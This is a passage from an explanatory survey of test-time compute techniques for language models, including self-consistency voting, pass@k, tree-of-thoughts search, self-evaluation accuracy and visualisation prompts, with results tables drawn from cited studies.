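votes are enough to return the right answer with probability at least 1 − δ. They also prove that with 1/Δ² votes or fewer, there are cases where voting still fails with a fixed probability, so the dependence on Δ² is unavoidable.

In the worked example, questions with p = 0.6 have a margin of 0.2. For 95% reliability, the formula gives 150 votes, though about 65 are enough in practice because the bound is conservative. With a margin of 0.02, it gives about 15,000. If the margin is negative, extra votes make the wrong answer more likely to win. With a perfect checker, the number of samples needed would instead be proportional to 1/Δ, because only one sample has to be correct.

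Real benchmarks contain questions with different success rates. In *Reasoning in Token Economies*, Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024) use this to explain why scores tend to rise smoothly as votes are added. Questions with *p* near 0 or 1 settle after a few votes, while those with *p* near one half need many more. They also found that voting often beat more elaborate prompting methods when both used the same amount of compute.

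### Answers a model can produce but not select

Pass@k can be much higher than the voted score. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew 10,000 responses per problem from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 128 problems from MATH. Pass@k rose from 82.9% at 100 samples to 98.44% at 10,000. They also tried three ways of selecting one answer per problem: a majority vote, the response that a separate scoring model rated highest, and a vote weighted by those ratings. Over the same range, the method that improved most rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%.

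The extra samples mostly add correct answers that are too rare to change which answer is most common. Selection is much easier when a program can check each response. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues with automatic tests, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of issues with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. If the tests are sound, a user can get close to the pass@k score in practice by choosing a response that passes them. However, Brown and colleagues found that the tests for 11.3% of the issues gave inconsistent results on the same solution.

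A correct final number can also come from bad reasoning, so Brown and colleagues read 105 reasoning chains behind correct GSM8K answers from the 8B model. More than 90% were valid, even on problems that the model rarely solved, so luck probably doesn't explain most of the high pass@k on GSM8K. Luck is harder to rule out for Pythia-160M, a tiny model whose score on MATH went from 0.27% with one sample to 57% with 10,000. Many MATH answers are small whole numbers, which a model can guess by chance in that many tries.

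One GSM8K problem shows how pass@k can reward a mistake. The problem's official answer was wrong. The 70B version of Llama-3 never gave that answer in 10,000 attempts, while the weaker 8B version did and received credit for it.

Bay and Yearick reanalysed the same data. On GSM8K, Llama-3-8B-Instruct was right in 77% of single attempts, its voted score levelled off at 87%, and its pass@10,000 was 100%. Voting therefore recovered 10 of the 23 points between a single attempt and pass@10,000. With only nine responses per problem, there are fewer problems where the model produces a correct answer but voting doesn't choose it. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) reports that this happened on 6.6% of MATH-500 problems for both GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen2.5-7B, because a wrong answer was more common.

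Anyone can reach the voted score without knowing the answers. Pass@k assumes a perfect checker, so it should count towards the elicitation gap only if the person using the model would have one.

### Mistakes that coincide

People often explain the limits of voting by saying that a model's errors are correlated. A standard formula from survey statistics converts *N* correlated votes into an effective number of independent ones,

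N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the average correlation between two attempts. At ρ = 0.3, eight votes count as only 2.6, as Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, calculates.

However, the formula can mislead if ρ is estimated across a whole benchmark. Bay and Yearick estimate ρ at 0.41 to 0.61 in the logs from Brown and colleagues. Two attempts at the same question tend to be right or wrong together because some questions are harder than others. Across repeated runs of the 1B model on one fixed question, they found a correlation of about 0.0007. Those attempts are practically independent, and voting fails when the most common answer is wrong. In the worked example, too, every attempt is independent and voting still cannot exceed 70%.

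The formula is still useful for estimating a model's average score. With ρ near 0.5, even 10,000 attempts at each question give an estimate only about as precise as two independent attempts per question would. An evaluator can get a more precise average by adding questions.

Nitarach tried to make votes more varied by using prompts with different instructions, such as starting with small cases or working backwards. The experiment ran gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, on a competition with 50 olympiad-level problems. Eight votes with identical prompts solved an average of 39.3 problems over 21 runs. An equal mix of four prompts solved 38, and two uneven mixes each solved 40. Nitarach ran each mix only once, and the identical-prompt runs ranged from 34 to 42, so these differences could easily be noise, though a large benefit seems unlikely. The alternative prompts were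 mostly weaker on their own, and sampling at a temperature of 1.0 already produced varied reasoning.

Using different models doesn't necessarily help either, since they can share misconceptions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put multiple-choice legal questions to 15 models. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, which is presented in the study as a sign that the models collectively know the answers. That is weak evidence, because 15 random guesses would include the right option on about 98.7% of four-option questions.

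### Answers that cannot be counted

Counting votes works only if a program can tell when two answers are the same, so the rule for matching answers is part of the protocol. Even in mathematics, a simple program will treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers and split their votes. Bay and Yearick could not report a voted score for the MATH logs because their program read only plain numbers, and many MATH answers are expressions.

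No two essays or summaries will match exactly, so every response would get one vote. Instead of counting votes, *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation* (2023) puts all the sampled responses into one prompt and asks the model to select the most consistent one. For example, when a question asks for a list of names, the model can choose the response whose names appear most often in the others, even if no two lists are identical.

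This extends voting to far more tasks, but the result also depends on how well the model compares long texts. *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning* (Oh and Lee, 2025) notes that such methods lose accuracy on short answers, where exact matches can be counted. Its method compares learned numerical summaries of the responses, and on average did better than both counting and asking the model.

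### What voting adds to reasoning models

Reasoning models may already check and correct themselves within one long chain, which could make voting over 40 chains redundant. On older benchmarks, voting does add little. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (Loo, 2025) measured Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 98% on MATH-500 with one response and 99.6% with 15, an improvement of a handful of problems at about 15 times the cost. A second model picked the consensus answer.

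But a model that scores 98% has only 2 points left to gain. On harder problems, the gains from voting are as large as they were in 2022. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) gives the following scores for gpt-oss-20b, a smaller OpenAI reasoning model. The first three tests are mathematics competitions, and the last contains olympiad-style science problems. The final column shows the share of single-attempt errors that voting removed.

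| Test | One attempt (%) | Voting plateau (%) | Errors removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 78.9 | 90.0 | 53 |
| BRUMO 2025 | 71.3 | 83.3 | 42 |
| HMMT February 2026 | 58.9 | 76.0 | 42 |
| FrontierScience-Olympiad | 33.8 | 50.0 | 24 |

In 2022, voting raised PaLM's score on GSM8K by 17.9 points and removed 41% of its errors, which is very close to the result on HMMT. In *Deep Think with Confidence* (2025), voting over 512 answers removed a similar share of the larger gpt-oss-120b's errors on BRUMO 2025, raising its score from 75.6% to 86.7%.

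Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested more directly whether reasoning changes the value of voting. Althoubi compared two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 model with reasoning mode on and off, using eight responses per problem on five benchmarks. Wrong answers to the same problem matched more often with reasoning on, for both model sizes and on all five benchmarks. For the 8B model on MATH-500, two wrong answers matched 51% of the time with reasoning on and 38% with it off.

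Wrong answers are harder to outvote when they agree, which should make voting less useful. But reasoning also leaves fewer problems for voting to correct. The share of problems on which fewer than half of the responses were right fell from 36.9% to 13.6% on average. In a wider comparison of four reasoning and four non-reasoning models on MATH-500, voting over eight answers added 1.1 points with reasoning and 3.5 without. In both groups, this was a quarter of the room for improvement. On the other four benchmarks, the reasoning models gained 16% of that room and the non-reasoning models 9%.

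These averages can hide many questions on which voting lowers accuracy. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that a majority vote lowered the expected accuracy of two small models on 56.6% and 65.7% of the questions in GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult four-option science questions. The loss on each question can be small, because if a model answers a question correctly 10% of the time, voting can lower its accuracy on that question by at most 10 percentage points.

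The evidence is mixed on whether giving more weight to confident responses works better than a plain vote. In 2022, Wang and colleagues weighted PaLM's votes by the probability of each response and got 74.1% on GSM8K, compared with 74.4% for a plain vote. Althoubi tried seven kinds of weighting with eight models on five benchmarks, and none of the 280 combinations was significantly better than a plain vote. The weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time. In *Deep Think with Confidence*, the best confidence-based method scored 89.9% with gpt-oss-120b on BRUMO 2025, compared with 86.7% for a plain vote, but other confidence-based methods scored below the plain vote. Some of the paper's methods discard the least confident responses, an approach Althoubi did not test.

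### Voting as a paid service

A provider can also sample the responses on its own servers, return the winning answer and charge for all the tokens. Sampling every question the same number of times wastes money on easy ones, so a provider may use a stopping rule that stops sampling once one answer is far enough ahead. Nitarach's system cancelled the remaining attempts when four of the eight agreed. Loo cites an earlier stopping rule that used up to 7.9 times fewer samples and lost less than 0.1% in accuracy.

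With such a rule, the number of votes differs from question to question, and the customer has to trust the provider's count. *Strategic Self-Consistency* (Qiu, Artola Velasco and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) shows how a dishonest provider could inflate that count. Suppose sampling stops when one answer leads by two votes. The first two responses are both A, so sampling should end, but the provider secretly draws a third response, B, and inserts it between them. The record is now A, B, A, and the one-vote lead appears to justify a fourth response. If that response is also A, the customer pays for four responses instead of two and sees a record that follows the rule at every step.

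A provider has the most opportunity to overcharge on hard questions, where the top two answers are nearly tied and a long run of votes looks plausible. In experiments with Llama, Qwen and distilled DeepSeek models, Qiu and colleagues found that a provider could still overcharge under the most powerful statistical audit that wrongly accuses an honest provider at most 10% of the time.

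## Searching over partial solutions: tree of thoughts on the Game of 24

Voting only compares finished answers, so it helps little when almost every attempt goes wrong at an early step. With *tree of thoughts*, the model proposes partial solutions, rates them, and continues only the promising ones. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tested the method on the Game of 24, in which the player has to make 24 from four given numbers by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing, using each number exactly once. OpenAI's GPT-4 solved 4% of the test puzzles with chain-of-thought prompting and 74% with tree of thoughts.

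### How the search works

Someone first has to decide what counts as one step, which Yao and colleagues call a "thought". A thought is one equation in the Game of 24, one word in a crossword, and a short plan in a writing task. It has to be small enough for the model to produce varied candidates, but large enough for the model to judge whether a candidate makes useful progress.

For long steps such as plans, the model writes several candidates independently, since they will differ anyway. For short steps such as equations, it lists several in one response to avoid repeats. To rate the candidates, the model either judges each one separately, for example as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", or compares several and votes for the best.

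An ordinary program decides which candidates to continue. In *breadth-first search*, it moves all the surviving partial solutions forward together:

1. Ask the model for possible next steps from each surviving partial solution.
2. Ask the model to rate every new partial solution.
3. Keep the *b* best and discard the rest.
4. Repeat until the solutions are complete, then return the best one.

The number *b* is the *beam width*. *Depth-first search* instead follows the most promising candidate until the solution is complete or the model rates it as hopeless. The program then backtracks, returning to the previous step and trying the next candidate there.

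### The puzzle 4, 9, 10, 13

One solution to this puzzle is (10 − 4) × (13 − 9) = 24. Each step replaces two numbers with one, so every solution takes three steps. The first step has six possible pairs, and each pair can give up to six results (a sum, a product, two differences and two quotients), for up to 36 possible first steps. The second step has up to 18 possibilities and the third has up to six, so there are at most 3,888 sequences. A short conventional program could check them all instantly, so the puzzle is only useful as a test of how well a language model searches.

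Suppose the model proposes these three first steps:

| First step | Numbers left | Can they make 24? |
|---|---|---|
| 13 − 9 = 4 | 4, 4, 10 | Yes |
| 10 − 4 = 6 | 6, 9, 13 | Yes |
| 4 + 9 = 13 | 10, 13, 13 | No |

With a beam width of two, a good rater would keep the first two. From 4, 4 and 10, the model might then propose 4 + 4 = 8, which leaves 8 and 10, or 10 − 4 = 6, which leaves 4 and 6. The rater should rate 8 and 10 "impossible", because no operation on them gives 24, and 4 and 6 "sure", because 4 × 6 = 24.

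A single chain of thought that begins with 4 + 9 can no longer reach 24. Yao and colleagues found that about 60% of GPT-4's chains had failed by the end of the first step. In their tree search, GPT-4 rated each candidate three times and the program kept the best five. They prompted GPT-4 to rate candidates by trying a few quick calculations, such as 5 + 5 + 14 = 24, and by using common sense, such as recognizing that 1, 2 and 3 are too small to reach 24.

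### Results on 100 puzzles

Yao and colleagues used 100 relatively hard puzzles, numbers 901 to 1,000 on a website that orders 1,362 puzzles by how long people take to solve them. The direct and chain-of-thought prompts both included five worked examples.

| Method | Puzzles solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Direct answer | 7.3 |
| Chain of thought | 4.0 |
| Most common answer from 100 chains | 9.0 |
| Direct answer, revised up to ten times with oracle feedback | 27 |
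| At least one of 100 direct answers correct | 33 |
| At least one of 100 chains correct | 49 |
| Tree of thoughts, beam width 1 | 45 |
| Tree of thoughts, beam width 5 | 74 |

Voting did badly because correct answers were too rare to win. The fairest comparison for tree search here is the 49% of games in which at least one of 100 chains was correct. This is a pass@100 score, which normally assumes a perfect checker, but simple arithmetic is enough to check a Game of 24 answer.

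Yao and colleagues report that the tree cost more per puzzle than 100 chains did, $0.74 against $0.47. They describe the token use as similar, at 6,700 generated tokens for the chains and 5,500 for the tree, but the tree also requires the model to read many more prompts. Their figure of 1,400 prompt tokens for the tree is probably a misprint for about 14,000. At GPT-4's 2023 prices of $0.03 per thousand tokens read and $0.06 per thousand written, $0.74 would pay for 5,500 written tokens and about 13,700 read, a total of 19,200, or about twice as many as the 100 chains used. Even so, spending the extra $0.27 on 57 more chains would be unlikely to add 25 points.

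For tree search, people also chose how to split the puzzle and wrote separate prompts for proposing and rating partial solutions. The 70-point gain over chain-of-thought prompting therefore reflects some human knowledge of the task as well as extra computation.

Yao and colleagues chose tasks that were hard for GPT-4, and the gains were much smaller on tasks it already did well. On 100 questions from each benchmark, a general-purpose version of the tree prompt scored 90% on GSM8K and 83% on StrategyQA, compared with 86% and 82% for chain of thought.

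### Writing and crosswords

In the writing task, GPT-4 had to produce four coherent paragraphs that ended in four given, unrelated sentences. With tree search, it wrote five plans, voted for the best, wrote five passages from that plan and voted again. GPT-4 also graded the results, and the average score out of 10 was 7.56 for tree search, 6.93 for chain of thought and 6.19 for direct answers. These scores may favour tree search because GPT-4 had also selected those passages. But human readers from the research team, who did not know which method had produced each passage, also preferred the tree-search passage in 41 of 100 pairs and the chain-of-thought passage in 21.

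Yao and colleagues used depth-first search, with a limit of 100 steps, on 20 five-by-five crosswords. The search got 60% of words right, compared with 15.6% for chain of thought, and solved four puzzles completely. Without backtracking, it got only 20% of words right.

In the crosswords, GPT-4 sometimes rated a correct grid "impossible" because it did not recognise a rare word, such as "agend", an old form of "agendum". When the program ignored these "impossible" ratings, the search reached three correct solutions it had missed before. But it also used more of its steps on hopeless grids, and the share of correct words in its final answers fell to 41.5%.

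### Comparing methods at equal cost

A method that makes a model write ten times as much text may beat a single chain simply because it uses more computation. In *Reasoning in Token Economies*, Wang and colleagues therefore compared elaborate methods with voting at similar budgets. They tested seven strategies:

| Strategy | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Self-consistency | Answers independently many times, and the most common answer wins |
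| Multi-agent debate | Answers as six separate copies, which read one another's answers and revise over three rounds |
| Reflexion | Judges its own answer, writes about what went wrong and tries again |
| Plan and solve | Writes a plan before solving the problem |
| Least-to-most | Splits the question into smaller ones and answers those first |
| Progressive hints | Uses its earlier answers as hints for the next attempt |
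| Tree of thoughts | Proposes, rates and selects partial solutions |

They ran the first six on 100 questions from each of five datasets: GSM8K, MATH, CommonsenseQA, TheoremQA (university-level mathematics) and HotpotQA (questions that require combining facts). In the main comparison, each method could use up to about 20 queries or 10,000 tokens per question, enough for 20 votes, a debate of 18 queries, or ten Reflexion attempts with nine reflections between them.

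Voting beat debate and Reflexion on every dataset except HotpotQA, where it did about as well. It also beat most versions of the other three strategies, although planning first and then voting did better on HotpotQA. The results were similar for several open-weight models.

Debate seems to lose because the copies influence one another. Their answers became less varied with each round, so a shared mistake could spread, whereas independent samples stay varied. Reading one another's answers also uses tokens. Reflexion beat voting by a wide margin when it had oracle feedback, but fell behind when GPT-4 had to judge its own answers.

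Which method appears better can depend on whether compute is measured in queries or tokens. Wang and colleagues built a strategy that generates four solutions per query. This strategy looked better than voting when they counted queries, but never outperformed it when they counted tokens.

Small differences in this study are uncertain because each dataset contributed only 100 questions. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) notes that Wang and colleagues gave no confidence intervals, and estimates that the 95% intervals would be about ±3 to ±8 points. The differences reported for tree search on the Game of 24 are much too large to be explained by sampling error.

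### Stronger and weaker proposers and raters

Wang and colleagues ran tree search on the same 100 Game of 24 puzzles that Yao and colleagues used. They varied which model proposed the steps and which rated them, using GPT-4 and the weaker GPT-3.5. The third column below shows how often the method's top answer was right, and the fourth shows how often any of its final answers was right. The beam width is five unless stated otherwise.

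| Proposer | Rater | Top answer right (%) | Any answer right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 74 | 76 |
| GPT-4, beam width 3 | GPT-4 | 77 | 77 |
| GPT-4, beam width 1 | GPT-4 | 65 | 65 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | 68 | 72 |
| GPT-4 | Random choice | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | 30 | 38 |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 25 | 35 |
| GPT-4, 100 chains | None | 17 | 56 |
| GPT-3.5, 100 chains | None | 4 | 46 |

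With GPT-4, tree search outperformed the other strategies under both scoring rules. Wang and colleagues report that the others soon stopped improving as their budget grew, so a larger budget would not have closed the gap.

They also conclude that GPT-3.5 does better with simple sampling than with tree search, but this is true only if any correct answer counts. By that measure, the 100 chains scored 46% and the tree 35%. When each method had to return one answer, the tree scored 25% and voting among the chains scored 4%. Sampling is therefore the better choice with GPT-3.5 for someone willing to check 100 answers.

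Using GPT-4 as both proposer and rater cost $159.87 for the 100 puzzles and scored 76% on the more generous count. Using GPT-3.5 as the rater instead lowered the cost to $33.53 and the score to 72%. With GPT-3.5 as the proposer and GPT-4 as the rater, the score was only 38%. Yao and colleagues had found the same pattern, with scores of 64% when GPT-3.5 was the rater and 31% when it was the proposer.

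A cheap rater was good enough for this puzzle, though a random one was useless. Rating is fairly easy in the Game of 24 because a model can often tell with a few quick sums whether two or three numbers will make 24. Proposing steps was harder for GPT-3.5, and the search fails if the right step is never proposed, however good the rater is.

### How well models judge their own answers

Rating is much harder on ordinary questions. Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether its own answers were correct and compared its judgements with the answer key. The last column, calculated from the other three, shows the score a rater would get by approving every answer.

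| Dataset | Right answers recognised (%) | Wrong answers recognised (%) | All judgements correct (%) | Approving everything (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 99.2 | 15.6 | 93.7 | 93.4 |
| MATH | 91.1 | 46.1 | 70.7 | 54.7 |
| TheoremQA | 94.5 | 23.2 | 54.7 | 44.2 |
| HotpotQA | 99.4 | 2.9 | 67.5 | 66.9 |
| CommonsenseQA | 98.7 | 6.0 | 90.1 | 90.7 |

GPT-4 scored 93.7% on GSM8K almost entirely by approving answers, most of which were right anyway. It caught only about one wrong answer in six. Answers were right 93.4% of the time overall and about 94.3% of the time when GPT-4 approved them, so its approval hardly helps in choosing between candidates. Its judgements clearly beat approving everything on only two datasets, MATH and TheoremQA. But most of its TheoremQA answers were wrong, so rejecting everything would have scored 55.8% there, slightly better than GPT-4 did.

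The accuracy of GPT-4's judgements also depended on the format in which it gave them. On MATH, 70.7% were correct when it answered yes or no, 61.3% when it gave a score from 1 to 10, and 53.7% when it gave a probability. In a separate test on 160 answers, asking it to reason before judging raised its accuracy by only one answer, from 78.75% to 79.375%. Its judgements were also less reliable on harder problems, where a search would depend on them most.

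### How accurate a rater has to be

Rating errors compound over a search. If each round of rating keeps at least one workable partial solution 90% of the time, and the rounds are independent, one will survive three rounds 73% of the time. At 80% per round, the figure is 51%. Over ten rounds at 90% per round, it is 35%.

In *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, Chen, White and colleagues (2024) measured how accurate the rater has to be. CodeLlama-13B wrote database queries for two benchmarks, Spider and Bird, and Python programs for GSM8K problems. The researchers compared tree search with *re-ranking*, in which the model writes several complete programs and the rater picks the best. To control the rater's accuracy, they used the correct results to rate programs, then reversed some of the ratings.

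When the rater was right at most 80% of the time, tree search did worse than re-ranking. It began to win at around 90%. Chen and colleagues then tried real models as raters. The table below gives the percentage of problems solved, first with re-ranking and then with tree search:

| Rater | Spider | Bird | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 58.3 → 56.2 | 18.0 → 14.0 | 47.0 → 50.0 |
| GPT-3.5, shown what each program outputs | 67.0 → 66.0 | 22.3 → 22.7 | 47.6 → 51.0 |
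| Perfect (simulated) | 71.0 → 76.2 | 27.0 → 29.3 | 64.1 → 73.0 |

Only the five-point gain on Spider with a perfect rater was statistically significant. The GSM8K gains look larger, but tree search was so slow that Chen and colleagues ran it on only 100 of their 500 questions. On Bird, tree search with the better-informed GPT-3.5 took 263 seconds per question, compared with 18 seconds for re-ranking.

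Running the programs helped far more than changing the search method. On Spider, GPT-3.5 chose a correct program over an incorrect one 67% of the time. This rose to 90% when it was given the programs' output, because it no longer chose programs that did not run. Including the output also improved re-ranking by almost nine points.

GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, preferred the correct program 93.8% of the time on GSM8K, above the 90% threshold. The earlier GPT-4 failed to spot its own wrong GSM8K answers in the study by Wang and colleagues, but GPT-4 Turbo was judging a weaker model's programs, whose mistakes were probably easier to spot. GPT-4 Turbo was the strongest rater Chen and colleagues measured, but they did not use it to guide a tree search because of the cost, so their results do not rule out a benefit from doing so.

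### How wide the search should be

*Caterpillar of Thoughts* (Azarmehr, Behnezhad and Ghafari, 2026) proves that a search with a perfect rater, one that gives the average number of steps each partial solution still needs, does best by keeping only one partial solution at a time. The search draws next steps from that partial solution until one leads to a better one, then continues from there. The resulting search tree is a single path with the discarded steps attached along it, like a caterpillar's legs.

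Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time, with no way to recover from a wrong one. An independent chain succeeds with probability (1/2)^10, or about one time in 1,024. A search that can detect a wrong step and redraw it needs two draws per step on average, or 20 in all. This advantage comes entirely from checking each step before continuing, so it disappears if the rater can't tell right steps from wrong ones.

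Real raters make mistakes, and keeping several candidates gives the search some protection against them. In Wang and colleagues' tests, raising the beam width from one to three added 12 points on the Game of 24, while going from three to five added nothing. Azarmehr and colleagues' narrow search solved 81% of the puzzles using 15,300 tokens per puzzle, while tree of thoughts solved 74% using 19,200. They report the better of two runs, so the real advantage may be smaller.

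*Multi-chain Graph Refinement and Selection for Reliable Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a later search method, which works forwards from the four numbers and backwards from 24, solved 100% of its test puzzles, compared with 93.7% for an earlier method, Forest of Thought. A conventional program matched the two directions of the search in the 100% result, so that score does not measure the language model alone.

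### Revising an answer or trying again

In *Self-Refine*, a model criticises its answer and rewrites it instead of choosing between candidates. Mirzaei compared this and six other strategies with voting, using equal compute. The study tested Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on 150 questions each from GSM8K and MATH-500. It did not include tree search.

For each strategy, Mirzaei measured how many tokens the model wrote and looked up how well voting did with the same number. No strategy reliably beat voting in any of the 36 comparisons. Strategies did reliably worse in ten, and in all ten the model had inspected its own work. Two of those ten results remained significant under a stricter correction for multiple comparisons.

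Self-Refine hardly changed the scores. In five of the six combinations of model and benchmark, it had the same accuracy as a single greedy chain, although it used about five or six times as many tokens. With the 7B model on MATH-500, Self-Refine and the greedy chain both scored 66.7%, while voting scored 73.0% with Self-Refine's token budget.

Mirzaei also tested selection on its own. The model wrote eight solutions and then either picked the best or left the choice to a vote:

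| Model | Benchmark | Model picks (%) | Vote (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | GSM8K | 71.3 | 79.3 |
| 1.5B | MATH-500 | 46.7 | 58.0 |
| 3B | GSM8K | 84.0 | 89.3 |
| 3B | MATH-500 | 52.0 | 69.3 |
| 7B | GSM8K | 90.7 | 92.7 |
| 7B | MATH-500 | 71.3 | 72.7 |

Since the solutions were the same, the whole difference comes from how one was chosen. The smallest model picked the first solution on the list about three-quarters of the time. At 7B, the remaining difference was too small to distinguish from chance, mainly because the model agreed with the vote more often. When they disagreed and exactly one was right, the vote was still usually the right one.

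A strategy's defining step can also go unused without anyone noticing. Reflexion tries again only if the model marks its own answer as wrong, and the 1.5B model marked every one of its answers as correct. Its Reflexion scores therefore came from single attempts, which made the strategy appear to need little compute and to be fairly effective.

These results apply to small models on mathematics problems with one correct answer. In Yao and colleagues' writing task, rewriting raised the average grade of direct answers from 6.19 to 7.67, slightly above the average for tree search. Unlike a mathematics answer, which is either right or wrong, an essay can improve in many small ways.

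### Tree search with reasoning models

Explicit search can still help reasoning models when a separately trained scorer guides it, but there is little evidence that the original tree-of-thoughts prompts would help. Reasoning models already do some searching on their own. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) describes how models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 check their work and try a different approach within the same response when an attempt fails.

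More of this internal search is associated with better play in games. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) reconstructs the moves that models considered while playing. gpt-oss-120b searched more and won more games at high reasoning effort than at medium. The extra search may not explain the extra wins, because higher effort also gives the model more tokens for everything else.

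Adding an outside search with a poor rater can make reasoning models less accurate. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) tested eight open-weight models, six of them reasoning models, on AIME competition mathematics and GPQA Diamond. The search kept the partial responses to which the model assigned the highest probability, without asking it to rate them. Accuracy fell sharply for DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B once the beam width exceeded two, and stayed flat or fell for gpt-oss-120b. Because probable text is not necessarily correct, the experiment tested a weak rater more than search in general.

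Trained raters have done better. *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* (2026) reports that, with a trained rater guiding its steps, Qwen2.5-3B, a non-reasoning model, came close to the accuracy of the much larger Qwen2.5-32B on three mathematics datasets.

The best evidence for reasoning models comes from *Thought-Level Beam Search for Reasoning* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2026). The method starts 256 attempts at each problem, and a small trained network uses the model's internal activations to score each attempt while it is running. At regular intervals, the program replaces the 16 lowest-scoring attempts with new ones that branch off from the highest-scoring. Attempts can branch only once they reach 12,000 tokens, because early scores are unreliable. The method then chooses an answer by a vote over the finished attempts, giving more weight to those with higher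 scores.

Yang and colleagues compared this search with a plain vote over 256 attempts, using three reasoning models of 4 to 14 billion parameters on five benchmarks. The search scored higher in all 15 comparisons, by 0.8 to 14.2 points, and used 20% to 69% fewer tokens. Many of the gains were small, and on AIME, which has 30 problems a year, one problem is worth 3.3 points.

The largest gain was for Qwen3-4B-Thinking on HMMT 2024, a mathematics competition, where accuracy rose from 50.8% to 65.0%. A simpler method with the same scorer, which stopped weak attempts without starting new branches, reached 61.7%. Most of the improvement therefore came from stopping weak attempts early, and branching from the good ones added the remaining 3.3 points.

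## Prompting a model to draw: visualisation prompts on grid and image tasks

People often solve spatial problems by sketching them. A *visualisation prompt* asks a language model to do the same: it is an instruction to draw the state of a problem, as a text grid, a map or an image, while solving it. Researchers use the name "visual reasoning" for such prompts, but also for methods that give the model new tools or further training:

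| Method | What the model does | What it needs besides a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Text grid | Types a grid of letters or emoji and continues from it | Nothing |
| Drawing by code | Writes a program that draws a picture, then looks at the picture | The ability to read images, and software that runs the program |
| Generated images | Reasons with newly made pictures as well as words | An image generator, or training in producing images |

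Only the text grid shows what an instruction can do by itself.

### One sentence and a text grid

Wu, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Mind's Eye of LLMs*, introduced *visualization-of-thought*, which consists of one instruction: "Visualize the state after each reasoning step." They tested it on GPT-4 at temperature zero with three kinds of problem:

- **Navigation in words.** A text describes a walk through a 3×3 grid with an object at each position, then a second walk. The model has to name the object at the end of the second walk. There were 200 such maps.
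- **Navigation on a map.** The model gets a map made of emoji and has to plan the whole route from a house to an office, or give the next move after part of the route. There were 496 maps and 2,520 next-move questions.
- **Tiling.** Two or three Tetris-like pieces are missing from a 5×4 rectangle. The model has to choose which of two versions of a piece, such as two rotations, fits. There were 796 questions.

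In one problem of the first kind, the nine objects included a cassette player, some wool, a conch and a moving van. GPT-4 drew the grid with one letter per object and redrew it after each move, marking its position. The first four moves went like this:

```
 Start        Right        Right        Up           Left
 S  B  M      S  B  M      S  B  M      S  B  M      S  B  M
 P  C  V      P  C  V      P  C  V      P  C [V]     P [C] V
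[T] W  C      T [W] C      T  W [C]     T  W  C      T  W  C
```

The next instruction was to go left again. GPT-4 could read from the last grid that this leads to P, a pot pie, without retracing the earlier moves. The main reason to expect drawing to help is that it records the state, so the model has less to track. The letter C is ambiguous, though, because it stands for both the conch and a confectionery store. GPT-4 avoided this problem by writing the full name beside each move.

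The table gives the percentage of correct answers. GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, saw the maps and rectangles as pictures.

| Setting | Whole route | Next move | Tiling | Navigation in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, "Let's think step by step" | 9.5 | 48.6 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| GPT-4, the same with drawing forbidden | 10.3 | 48.5 | 47.0 | 35.5 |
| GPT-4V, "Let's think step by step" | 5.7 | 46.6 | 49.6 | – |
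| GPT-4, visualisation prompt | 14.7 | 55.3 | 63.9 | 59.0 |

The visualisation prompt added 5 to 10 points to the step-by-step score. The gain on navigation in words was only ten questions out of 200 and was not statistically significant. The scores are also low. Someone guessing would get about half of the tiling questions right, because each has two options, and about half of the next moves right if they noticed that the road always turns at a right angle. So step-by-step reasoning did little or no better than informed guessing on these two tasks, and drawing improved the scores modestly.

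GPT-4 often drew grids without being asked to. In the tiling task, Wu and colleagues found that it used drawings to track the state in 57% of responses to the step-by-step prompt, compared with 87% under the visualisation prompt. The size of the gain therefore depends on the baseline, as it does for step-by-step prompts. On navigation tasks described in words, the visualisation prompt scored 5 points higher than ordinary step-by-step reasoning and 23.5 points higher than reasoning with drawing forbidden.

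The exact wording of the prompt also mattered. When Wu and colleagues removed the word "reasoning" from the instruction, GPT-4 often drew only after giving its answer, too late for the drawing to help. On navigation in words, telling it to use ASCII art (pictures made of typed characters) raised the share of responses with a drawing for every step from 20% to 98.5%. Accuracy rose only from 59.0% to 62.5%, so missing drawings were not the main cause of GPT-4's errors.

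Weaker models gained less. Llama-3-70B improved on navigation but not on tiling, and the results for GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-8B were mixed.

### How often the drawings were right

An error in one drawing can cause errors in every later step. The model must also copy the unchanged squares each time it redraws a grid, so on a 7×9 map it could get any of 63 squares wrong.

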